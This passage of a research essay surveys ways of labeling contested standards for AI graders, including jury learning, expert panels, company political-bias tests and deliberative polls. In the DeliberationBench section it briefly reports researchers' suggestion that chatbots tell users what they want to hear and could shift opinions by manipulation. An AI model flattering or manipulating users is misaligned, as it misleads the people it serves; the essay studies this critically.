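In Davani and colleagues' system, every labeler has an equal vote at the end. Gordon and colleagues wanted to let the developer choose who votes. They worked with 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of about 17,000 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The labelers also stated their gender, race, age, education, political affiliation, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the labelers disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

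The procedure, called jury learning, has six steps.

1. Train a model to predict how each labeler would rate a new comment. Gordon and colleagues borrowed the design from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer will like a film. The model combines the comment's text, the labeler's groups and the labeler's individual identity. The groups help because most people rated only 20 comments, and the identity allows for people who differ from their group.
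2. Allocate the seats of a jury, normally twelve, by group. A developer might ask for six conservatives and six liberals, or name particular people.
3. Fill the seats by drawing labelers at random from those groups, and repeat this to get 100 different juries.
4. Predict each juror's rating and take the average within each jury.
5. Take the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. Gordon and colleagues call this the median of means.
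6. Show the dissent, including each juror's predicted vote and the share of juries that would have ruled the other way.

Suppose someone posts a joke about people who pray before meals. The model predicts that labelers who consider religion important would rate it 1.6 on average, and that everyone else would rate it 0.6. A developer who gives three of the twelve seats to religious labelers can expect an average of

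(3 × 1.6 + 9 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.85

This average is below the threshold of 1, so the joke stays up. With six religious jurors the average is 1.10 and the joke counts as toxic, even though nobody has relabeled a comment or retrained the model.

Actual juries' averages would vary around these figures, because religious people don't all react alike. If five juries with three religious members had averages of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.80, the mean would be 1.02 and the joke would be removed because of one unusual jury. The median is 0.85, so the joke stays up, and the developer can see that one jury in five would have removed it.

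Gordon and colleagues added two extensions. A search for a "counterfactual jury" finds the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. In the example, five religious jurors would be enough. In a "conditional jury", some seats depend on the comment, so women might get six extra seats when a comment concerns the #MeToo movement.

A jury can have six seats for each of two opposing sides, but this doesn't ensure that both sides accept the verdict. If six jurors rate a comment 2.2 and the other six rate it 0, the average is 1.1 and the comment counts as toxic, although half the jury saw nothing wrong with it. The same model could also report each side's average separately, which would provide the two numbers needed to apply Stray's rule.

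Jury learning leaves open who gets to choose the jurors. Gordon and colleagues say that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they recommend that companies publish their juries' composition.

### Accuracy and the moderators' juries

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on comments it had not seen in training. Its predictions of an individual's rating were off by an average of 0.61 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives each comment a single score. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black labelers and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian labelers, so the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared.

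A version that had the labelers' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement in this dataset came from information about individuals. How well group membership predicts labels varies from task to task.

The researchers also tested predictions for whole juries, using 550 sets of ten people who had rated the same comment. Jury learning missed the average of the ten ratings by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. The standard classifier had no information about who was on the jury, so it could not adjust for an unusually strict or lenient group.

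Eighteen moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, were then asked to each compose a jury for an imaginary platform after looking at sample comments. Compared with the original dataset, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, but nearly the same shares of liberals and conservatives. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted. The moderators were mainly trying to include people who might be harmed, rather than to balance two sides.

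On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. They tended to reverse decisions about divisive comments. Pairs of labelers disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose decisions were reversed, and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

That 14% figure probably overstates the effect of jury composition. Jury learning predicts ratings more accurately than the standard classifier, so some verdicts would have flipped even with a jury that matched the dataset's proportions. The platform was also imaginary, so the study can't show whether a community living under the new verdicts would have preferred them.

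### What has followed since 2022

Newer systems have overtaken jury learning. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with several subnetworks. It makes each prediction using the two or three that best suit the text and the labeler's demographics. The paper compares this model with an updated version of jury learning and other systems on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best systems, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which Gordon and colleagues had used. This is possibly because jury learning relies on information about individual labelers, and only 40% of the labelers in that dataset appeared in both the training and the test data, compared with at least 85% in the others.

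Researchers now compare such systems in a public contest called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams worked on four datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each labeler's answer.

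The three systems that best predicted the distribution of answers all predicted individual labelers' answers and added them up. This supports the perspectivists' claim that modeling individuals is useful even when only the crowd matters. The overall winner gave a large language model as many of a labeler's past answers as would fit and asked it to predict the next one. Past answers helped a great deal, but adding demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller, older type of model, did get some benefit from nationality and ethnicity.

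Predicting individuals was still hard. A baseline that always gave the most common answer came fifth of eleven entries on that task. In the irony dataset, which had 506 labelers, only the winning system did significantly better than the baseline, getting 28.9% of labels wrong compared with the baseline's 31.6%. Every labeler in the test data had also appeared in training, so the contest didn't test predictions for new people. None of the datasets concerned a political standard.

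Today's language models may still need training on people's disagreements, even though they have read many arguments from every side. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary chatbots with reasoning models, whose developers had trained them on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics. The models estimated how people's labels would divide on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models gave the better estimate in only 18% of comparisons. Asking an ordinary chatbot to think step by step tended to help, so the problem seems to be the training rather than reasoning itself. The reasoning models came from the DeepSeek-R1 series of early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. It is still a reason to check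 an automated grader on divided items before relying on it to represent a divided public.

### Between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) examines what majority voting does to a contested boundary. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labeled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. When two people chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive", a majority vote recorded only "hate speech".

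Labelers disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. In 405 of these cases (42.6%), they all agreed that the post was harmful and differed only over whether it was hateful or offensive. The researchers describe this as a concentration of disagreement at the boundary. The concentration is fairly mild, since an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put about a third of the disputes on each.

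These disputes seem to come from labelers judging the severity of the same insult differently, not from careless reading. The labelers had highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, both people had highlighted at least half of the words that either one had, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. With only three labelers per post, though, the researchers can't tell a lasting difference in standards from a passing one.

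They trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate head for each of 106 labelers, averaging the heads' predictions. The last column of the table gives each model's average confidence, from 0 to 1, when it was wrong about a post on the boundary.

| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts with majority label "offensive" | Confidence when wrong |
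|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 0.65 |
| One head per labeler | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 0.50 |

The model trained on majority labels was overconfident on exactly the posts that people dispute. Separate heads reduced this overconfidence but lowered accuracy on those posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix this with a better model and should change how they collect labels, for instance by using a graded scale of harm and recruiting labelers from the communities that the posts target. They add that these labelers would need fair pay, warnings and psychological support, because they would be reading abuse aimed at themselves.

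The accuracy figures are less damaging to perspectivism than they look, because they measure agreement with the majority label, a test a perspectivist would reject. A model that matches the one dissenter out of three is counted as wrong. But the model with separate heads matched a minority label only slightly more often than the model trained on majority labels, on 31% of disputed posts compared with 29%. This is probably because the averaging at the end still lets the majority outvote everyone else. Jury learning might do better, but the researchers couldn't test it because HateXplain has no demographic information about its labelers.

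### One answer in the end

The obvious objection to perspectivism is that the disagreement has to be resolved before the evaluator can be used. A platform has to remove a comment or leave it up, and reinforcement learning needs one number for each reply. It may therefore seem simpler to resolve the disagreement at the start.

Some evaluators, such as moderation systems, can act on the clear cases and pass the disputed ones to a person, so the lower confidence of the separate heads is useful even when their verdicts are poor. That doesn't help much with a reward model, because people can't review every reply it scores. A developer could leave the disputed replies out of training, but the chatbot would then learn nothing about the cases for which the developer wanted a contested standard.

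Fleisig and colleagues point out that one output can sometimes satisfy people who seem to disagree. If one labeler prefers a reply because it is concise and another prefers a different reply because it doesn't discriminate, a chatbot can write a third with both qualities. This works well for systems that write text, and it resembles searching for a reply both sides approve of. It doesn't help a classifier that has to judge a comment somebody else wrote.

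Gordon and colleagues accept that many tasks require a single decision, and they use a median of means to make it. Their better defense is that keeping individual labels lets the developer decide later how to combine them. Suppose a company trains an evaluator on majority labels about rent control and later decides that tenants had too little say. If it discarded the individual labels, it has to collect new ones. With jury learning, it can adjust the jury's makeup in an afternoon, see which verdicts change, and show the old and new juries to anyone who objects. It can also try a majority vote, a jury and Stray's rule on the same predictions before choosing one. Perspectivism therefore makes the choice of rule easier to postpone and revise, which is an advantage when the standard is contested and likely to change.

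The advantage depends on accurate predictions for the people a majority vote would have overruled. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found that they were worse at predicting labelers who often disagreed with others than those who usually agreed. Labelers who had supplied more labels were not significantly easier to predict, so asking dissenters to label more items may not fix the problem. Carelessness could explain part of the pattern, since someone who clicks at random will disagree with others and be impossible to predict. The researchers also left out demographics, so the result doesn't apply directly to jury learning. But if it holds there too, a developer could give dissenters half the seats on a jury and still predict their votes less accurately than the other jurors' votes.

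## The case for impartial experts and written rules

Stray and the perspectivists both start by asking labelers what they personally think of an output. Many developers would rather tell labelers what to look for. Similarly, when a landlord and a tenant take a dispute to court, the judge hears both of them, gives neither a vote, and applies a law that existed before the dispute. People who favor this approach think a contested standard needs clear rules, or at least judges who can put their own politics aside, and they see little reason to have partisans set it.

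### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of instructing labelers. Under the descriptive paradigm, the developer asks labelers for their own views, and the resulting labels resemble a very detailed opinion survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, the developer chooses one belief about, for example, what counts as hateful, writes it into guidelines, and has labelers apply it whether or not they share it.

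Stray's approval surveys and jury learning both need descriptive labels. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones, because it wants every moderator to reach the same verdict on the same post. Röttger and colleagues don't think either paradigm is better in general. They object that most datasets fall in between, with instructions that neither invite opinions nor rule them out. The resulting labels poorly reflect both what people believe and what any particular rule requires.

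Written instructions also make disagreements easier to interpret. When labelers give their own opinions, the developer can't easily tell a real difference of view from carelessness. If two labelers applying the same rule disagree, either someone misapplied it or the rule is unclear. The developer can train the labeler who misapplied the rule, or rewrite the rule if it is unclear.

Röttger and colleagues tested the two paradigms on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 60 labelers to three groups of 20, and each labeler marked every post as hateful or not.

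| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Asked the same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If every labeler gave the same label to a random 80% of posts and the other label to the rest, two labelers would still match on 68% of posts (0.8² + 0.2²). The 73.9% agreement in the first group is only slightly better than that.

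The group given a short definition did no better than the group asked for opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Without detailed guidance, people seem to fall back on their own views even when they are asked about criteria. A developer who tells labelers to reward "balanced" answers, with one sentence of explanation, is probably collecting their opinions.

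If detailed rules bring agreement up to 94%, as in the second row, the choice of labelers has much less influence on the result, and a developer thinking of recruiting opposed labelers could spend the money on better guidelines instead. But Röttger and colleagues didn't select labelers by their politics or give them any stake in the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether committed opponents would apply a rule they disliked as faithfully.

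Rules also don't cover everything. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Sap and others showing that targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't remove it. They therefore recommend hiring labelers from varied backgrounds even when the aim is to apply a single rule.

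### Experts instead of partisans

When a rule doesn't cover a case, somebody has to use judgment, and the company Forum AI sells the judgment of experts. Campbell Brown, a former news anchor who later ran Meta's work with news organizations, founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI safety at Meta. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* describes a network of more than 500 experts, including former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, a Democrat; former House speaker Kevin McCarthy, a Republican; the historian Niall Ferguson; and the CNN anchor Fareed Zakaria.

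Forum AI therefore recruits experts from both parties, but it doesn't want them to represent those parties. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* compares a good evaluator to a federal judge or an experienced foreign correspondent, who may have political opinions but can set them aside and state an opponent's case fairly. The company says it will always seek a diverse panel, but warns that striving for a "perfectly balanced nose count" can undermine independent thinking, which it considers more important. It also wants different kinds of expertise. When there are reports of a disputed military strike, for example, a former official may understand the governments' motives, while an investigative journalist may be quicker to notice that an account presented as first-hand isn't.

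The argument is strongest when a question depends on facts that few people know. Suppose a chatbot explains the negotiations over Iran's nuclear program and leaves out the best argument on each side. A typical liberal and a typical conservative might both approve, because neither knows what is missing. An expert from either party would notice the omissions. Andrew Hall, who ran the surveys of perceived slant and advises Forum AI, adds in its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that checking whether an answer takes the side you like "confuses partisanship for truth". He wants an answer to be decisive when the evidence clearly points one way, even if that annoys someone.

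The case for impartial experts is weaker on questions of value. Stray's survey asks people whether a reply fairly represents their own view, and someone who opposes abortion can judge that better than a professor who has studied abortion opponents. Impartiality is also much harder to check than party membership. Forum AI responds that its experts work under their own names and have spent decades building reputations they don't want to lose. That probably discourages carelessness. But a politician's reputation depends heavily on their own party, so the wish to protect it could just as well push an expert who is a politician toward the party line.

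### From expert to automated grader

A few hundred experts can't read millions of chatbot replies, so Forum AI trains automated graders to imitate the experts. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the process.

1. Staff collect political questions of the kind that people put to chatbots.
2. They interview experts at length about what a good answer looks like, and turn the interviews into criteria, for instance on the use of evidence or the range of sources.
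3. The experts apply the criteria to real replies. Where they reach different conclusions in good faith, the staff revise the criteria and try again, until the experts' ratings are consistent and they recognize the results as their own judgment.
4. Staff then calibrate language models on both the experts' ratings and their reasoning, and refine the models until their scores correlate strongly with the experts'.

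The company sends the hardest cases to a bipartisan panel and its own leadership. It says the graders aim for the central tendency of expert opinion, so they may take one defensible position where experts disagree.

The third step matters most for a contested standard because revised criteria can produce agreement in two ways. Experts may discover that they had misunderstood each other, or the staff may replace a question the experts can't agree on with one they can. Two experts who disagree about whether an answer on rent control is fair may agree about whether it mentions the effect on new construction. The second question is easier to grade, but it doesn't settle whether the answer is fair.

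Forum AI's account of the process gives no figure for how well the graders match the experts, but Brown gave one in an interview with TechCrunch. According to a summary by AI Directory, she said the company aims for its graders to match the experts' consensus about 90% of the time and has reached that level. This is the company's claim about its own product, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with each other or how their verdicts are distributed. If experts accept 85% of answers, a grader that accepts everything will match them 85% of the time. A replication would also need to include the answers on which the experts reached no consensus, since those are the ones people fight about.

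Forum AI is more independent than an AI company's in-house team, but it charges a monthly fee for a service designed to help AI companies. Axios reports that Forum AI's investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company. Some of the experts are paid and others own shares in Forum AI.

### How AI companies grade political fairness

The largest AI companies mostly rely on written rules and their own models. Anthropic's paired-prompt test, described earlier, gives a low score to a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. In November 2025 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

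Later Claude models scored 95% and 96% in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026). *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports the newest result, 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 14, 2026). The site did not find the number of pairs, the grader or a margin of error for that result on the Anthropic pages it checked. If Anthropic used the original 1,350 pairs and each one either passed or failed, about 14 would have failed, compared with about 68 at 95%.

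The site also ran its own small test, with 36 pairs and graders from two other companies. Sonnet 5.5 passed on 36 pairs with one grader and 35 with the other, while Haiku 5.5 passed on 34 and 35. These results are consistent with a 99% pass rate, but with so few pairs they are also consistent with rates in the 80s.

OpenAI published its own test for political bias in October 2025. Staff wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode then graded the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked whether the chatbot dismissed the user's view, amplified the user's slant, stated political opinions as its own, covered one side more fully, or refused without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged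 questions caused more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on October 20, still refers to this test and gives no new scores.

Neither company describes any role for partisan raters. OpenAI's staff wrote reference answers and checked the grader against them. Anthropic says it used Claude "instead of human raters", and doesn't say who the human graders were in the exercise it cites for comparison. It is working with three outside organizations on a wider review of how its models handle free expression, but that review is separate from the scoring. The absence of partisan raters is a little odd in Anthropic's case, because one of its stated aims is for Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. Checking whether conservatives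 recognize a description of their views, for example, would require asking some of them.

A company can run an automated test on thousands of replies before every release and compare the results with last year's. Anthropic has also released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat its test.

But the results can differ greatly from what the public sees. OpenAI applied its grader to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of American conversations on its Claude app touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's figure would come to less than 0.2% of political responses. In Hall's first survey, by contrast, people of both parties saw a leftward slant in the replies to most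 of the questions. That survey covered older models and used divisive questions, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

Grok similarly did well on Anthropic's test but came out furthest left in Hall's newer survey. Both results could be right, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean one way when asked a plain question.

### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

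American companies also have a commercial reason to publish such scores. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to "ideological agendas". In December the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued a memorandum implementing the order. According to Hall's summary for Forum AI, the memorandum requires the AI that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Shortly before the deadline, Hall wrote that agencies had no established way to test for either quality. He thinks the government can set ground rules but should not judge individual answers,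 because that would amount to state control of information.

### AI judges in place of the two sides

A developer might try to get the benefits of opposed labelers by having AI models play the two sides instead of hiring people. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight language models through 20 role-played political dilemmas, such as a workplace deciding whether to unionize. Other models then judged how strongly each response expressed ten values, five liberal and five conservative. The combined score runs from −100 (entirely right-leaning) to +100 (entirely left-leaning).

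Because any judge might have its own slant, Khetan and Khetan picked three that had landed at different points on the political spectrum in their early experiments. Grok 4.1 was the furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini the furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in between. The three agreed closely, with a weighted kappa (which counts large differences more heavily than small ones) between 0.84 and 0.91.

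A calibration test suggests that the judges' agreement was not a bipartisan consensus. The three judges scored three control responses, and the averages were +50.1 for one written to lean left, −62.3 for one written to lean right and +15.5 for one written to be balanced. Either the balanced response leaned left, or all three judges place the center too far to the right and so score balanced text as left-leaning. Their scores for that response had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so the supposed left-wing and right-wing judges hardly differed. Averaging judges' scores removes bias only if the judges have different biases, and these seem to share one.

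The choice of zero matters for the results. Seven of the eight models had positive averages, from about 25 for Claude to 39 for Llama, and Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the true center is +15.5, Claude is only about 9 points to the left and Grok is 23 points to the right. Khetan and Khetan chose the judges based on the values those models expressed when they were tested, but a model that expresses conservative values in a role-play won't necessarily grade as a conservative would. The calibration compared the judges with prepared responses, not with the verdicts of actual liberals and conservatives.

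*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* represents the two political sides in its left-wing and right-wing reference replies rather than in its judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes those replies and does the grading. The reward multiplies the balance score by the helpfulness score, so a useless reply gets no reward, however balanced it is. Other training prompts reward helpfulness alone.

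The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts, then tested it on matched requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 scored whether the model's tone and framing were the same for both subjects in a pair, and separately whether its replies were helpful. The consistency score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the leading models tested, scored 47.4% for consistency and 87.6% for helpfulness.

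These are large gains, and using a different company's model for the final test guards against the possibility that the chatbot merely learned Gemini's quirks. The ranking of models also stayed the same when other leading models did the judging. But the three PoliticsBench judges came from different companies too, and the center they agreed on may have been in the wrong place. The study therefore shows that training can make a chatbot treat paired subjects more alike, as judged by AI models. A survey like the PARETO study could test whether liberals and conservatives would notice the change or approve of it.

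### Who writes the rule

But someone still has to write the rules. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing prescriptive guidelines means deciding which belief to encode, and that the result may disregard minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the decision. A developer who hires neutral labelers to apply a rule is still making a political choice, but earlier and with fewer people involved.

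Sometimes the choice is how to interpret one word. OpenAI's grader penalizes a reply for covering one side more fully where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Most people would accept that rule but disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate. In consistency training, the choice is which subjects to pair. The researchers treat Islam as a left-coded subject and Christianity as its right-coded counterpart, and count it as bias if a chatbot criticizes one more harshly than the other. Someone who thinks the two religions differ in ways that matter, or that neither belongs to a political side, would reject the test whatever its results.

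Defenders of written rules can fairly answer that everyone can at least see the rule. A critic can point to the word "legitimate" and propose another. When 500 labelers give a reply an average approval of 0.68, nobody can say exactly what standard they applied, so a critic has no wording to dispute. Röttger and colleagues list this visibility as a main benefit of prescriptive labeling, because it lets people challenge the belief that a model encodes.

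Publishing a rule still doesn't give users a say in it. The landlord and the tenant accept the judge partly because voters can replace the legislators who wrote the law, whereas users can't vote out the people who write a company's grading instructions. A published rule also needs interpreting. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of its paired prompts, GPT-5 and Claude sometimes read the same instructions differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree, while Claude failed such pairs because one side had received less substance.

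One compromise would be to have the opponents help write the rule and let impartial people or models apply it. This would cost much less than having both sides label every item, and each side would have agreed to the standard in advance. But opponents often reach agreement by choosing vaguer words. Landlords and tenants could probably agree to a rule that answers about rent control must be "fair to everyone affected". Labelers given that rule would be in much the same position as Röttger and colleagues' third group, who had a short definition of hate speech and agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions.

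## The case for having opponents deliberate before they label

A labeler who rates an answer about refugees usually reads it once and gives a first reaction based on what she already knows. Supporters of deliberation think a contested standard needs considered judgments. Like Stray, they would recruit opponents, but they would have the opponents study the arguments and talk to each other before labeling.

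The reasoning comes from political theory. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, point out that someone with one opinion among millions has little reason to study an issue. Most people also discuss politics mainly with those who agree with them, so many partisans have never seriously considered the other side's arguments. A labeler paid by the item has hardly more reason to study the issues. Deliberation might therefore expose omissions that labelers on both sides would otherwise miss, without letting experts decide the verdict.

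### Deliberative polling

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the best-known procedure in the 1980s. A deliberative poll has six steps.

1. Organizers draw a random sample of the public, balanced to resemble the whole population.
2. The participants take a survey before they see any material.
3. They read a briefing that sets out the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other checks it for accuracy and balance.
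4. They discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups. A moderator makes sure that both sides' arguments come up, without revealing any personal view.
5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of opposing experts.
6. The participants take the survey again, in private.

Where possible, a control group takes both surveys but gets no briefing or discussion. Unlike citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries, a deliberative poll does not try to reach a joint recommendation. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes the online platform on which Stanford has hosted dozens of these polls since 2018. Nobody asks the platform's groups of 8 to 15 people to agree or to persuade each other.

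A random sample includes opponents only in proportion to their numbers. A developer could recruit equal numbers from each side and keep the other five steps.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 took the same surveys at home. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized because, at the start, at least 15% of one party was at one end of the scale, at least 15% of the other party was at the opposite end, and most of each party leaned toward its own end.

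The table shows average ratings for five of the 26, before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
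| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the change was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20. People who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their counterparts on the other side on all 26. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, since someone at the end of a scale can only move inward, but the difference from the control group was still significant on every proposal. Each party also felt warmer toward the other. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

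On all five proposals in the table, both parties moved in the same direction. Republicans moved more on immigration, and Democrats moved more on expensive economic programs. This suggests that participants were responding to arguments rather than simply meeting in the middle. It also means that the outcome depends on which arguments they hear, so whoever writes the briefing and invites the experts has some power over the standard, much like whoever writes a company's rubric.

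Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). Some of the effects had faded, but the participants still differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote.

The Dallas participants did not label anything, however, and a Republican who has become friendlier to refugees may still judge the fairness of an answer about refugees exactly as before. The participants' warmer feelings toward their opponents may be more relevant to labeling. Some participants in the PARETO study seemed to object to any reply that gave the other side a paragraph, and people who dislike their opponents less might object less often, though no one seems to have tested this.

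### Deliberative polls about AI

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if, for instance, the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

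A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which concerns algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67.

A company could write conclusions like these into a rubric, but they are too general to grade a particular answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls more directly, evaluating a chatbot by whether the chatbot changes people's minds in the same direction as deliberation did. Opponents who disagree about which way a chatbot should move its users can still accept this test, as long as they agree that deliberation is a legitimate way to change one's mind.

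Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four earlier polls, including America in One Room and a 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading chatbots, three-quarters of them about a set of these proposals and the rest about travel. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls among those who discussed the proposals, but not among those who talked about travel. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points in the original polls, was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, though they did not test this.

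The researchers also advise developers not to train chatbots to match the polls. A chatbot could produce the same shifts by manipulation, and a well-informed one might sometimes improve on the polls and lose points for it. The polls also go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. The six chatbots' effects on opinion did not differ significantly, so developers can't yet use the test to tell which is better.

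### Labelers who discuss disputed items

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, had labelers themselves deliberate. They take almost the opposite view to the perspectivists. They argue that unless a researcher is deliberately collecting different viewpoints, disagreement means the task is badly designed or described, and labelers should end up agreeing on every item. In their procedure, labelers first agree on what the key concepts mean, then label alone, compare results and trace each dispute to its source. They revise unclear guidelines, which may mean starting over, and abandon the task if they can't agree on what it is.

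That last rule is hard to apply when the standard is contested. A landlord and a tenant asked to label answers about rent control as fair or unfair might never agree on what "fair" means. Deliberating first would at least let the developer discover this before paying for thousands of labels.

Mike Schaekermann and others (2018) studied crowd workers who discussed their labels in real time, and found that discussion may also fail to settle a dispute when the item is ambiguous or lacks context. Two people can argue at length about whether "nice work" is an insult if they can't see the comment it was replying to.

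*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) treats ambiguity and disagreement differently. Labelers mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. Wide ranges mean that individual labelers are unsure, so they get more context on the item. Ranges that don't overlap mean that labelers are sure but disagree, so they discuss the item.

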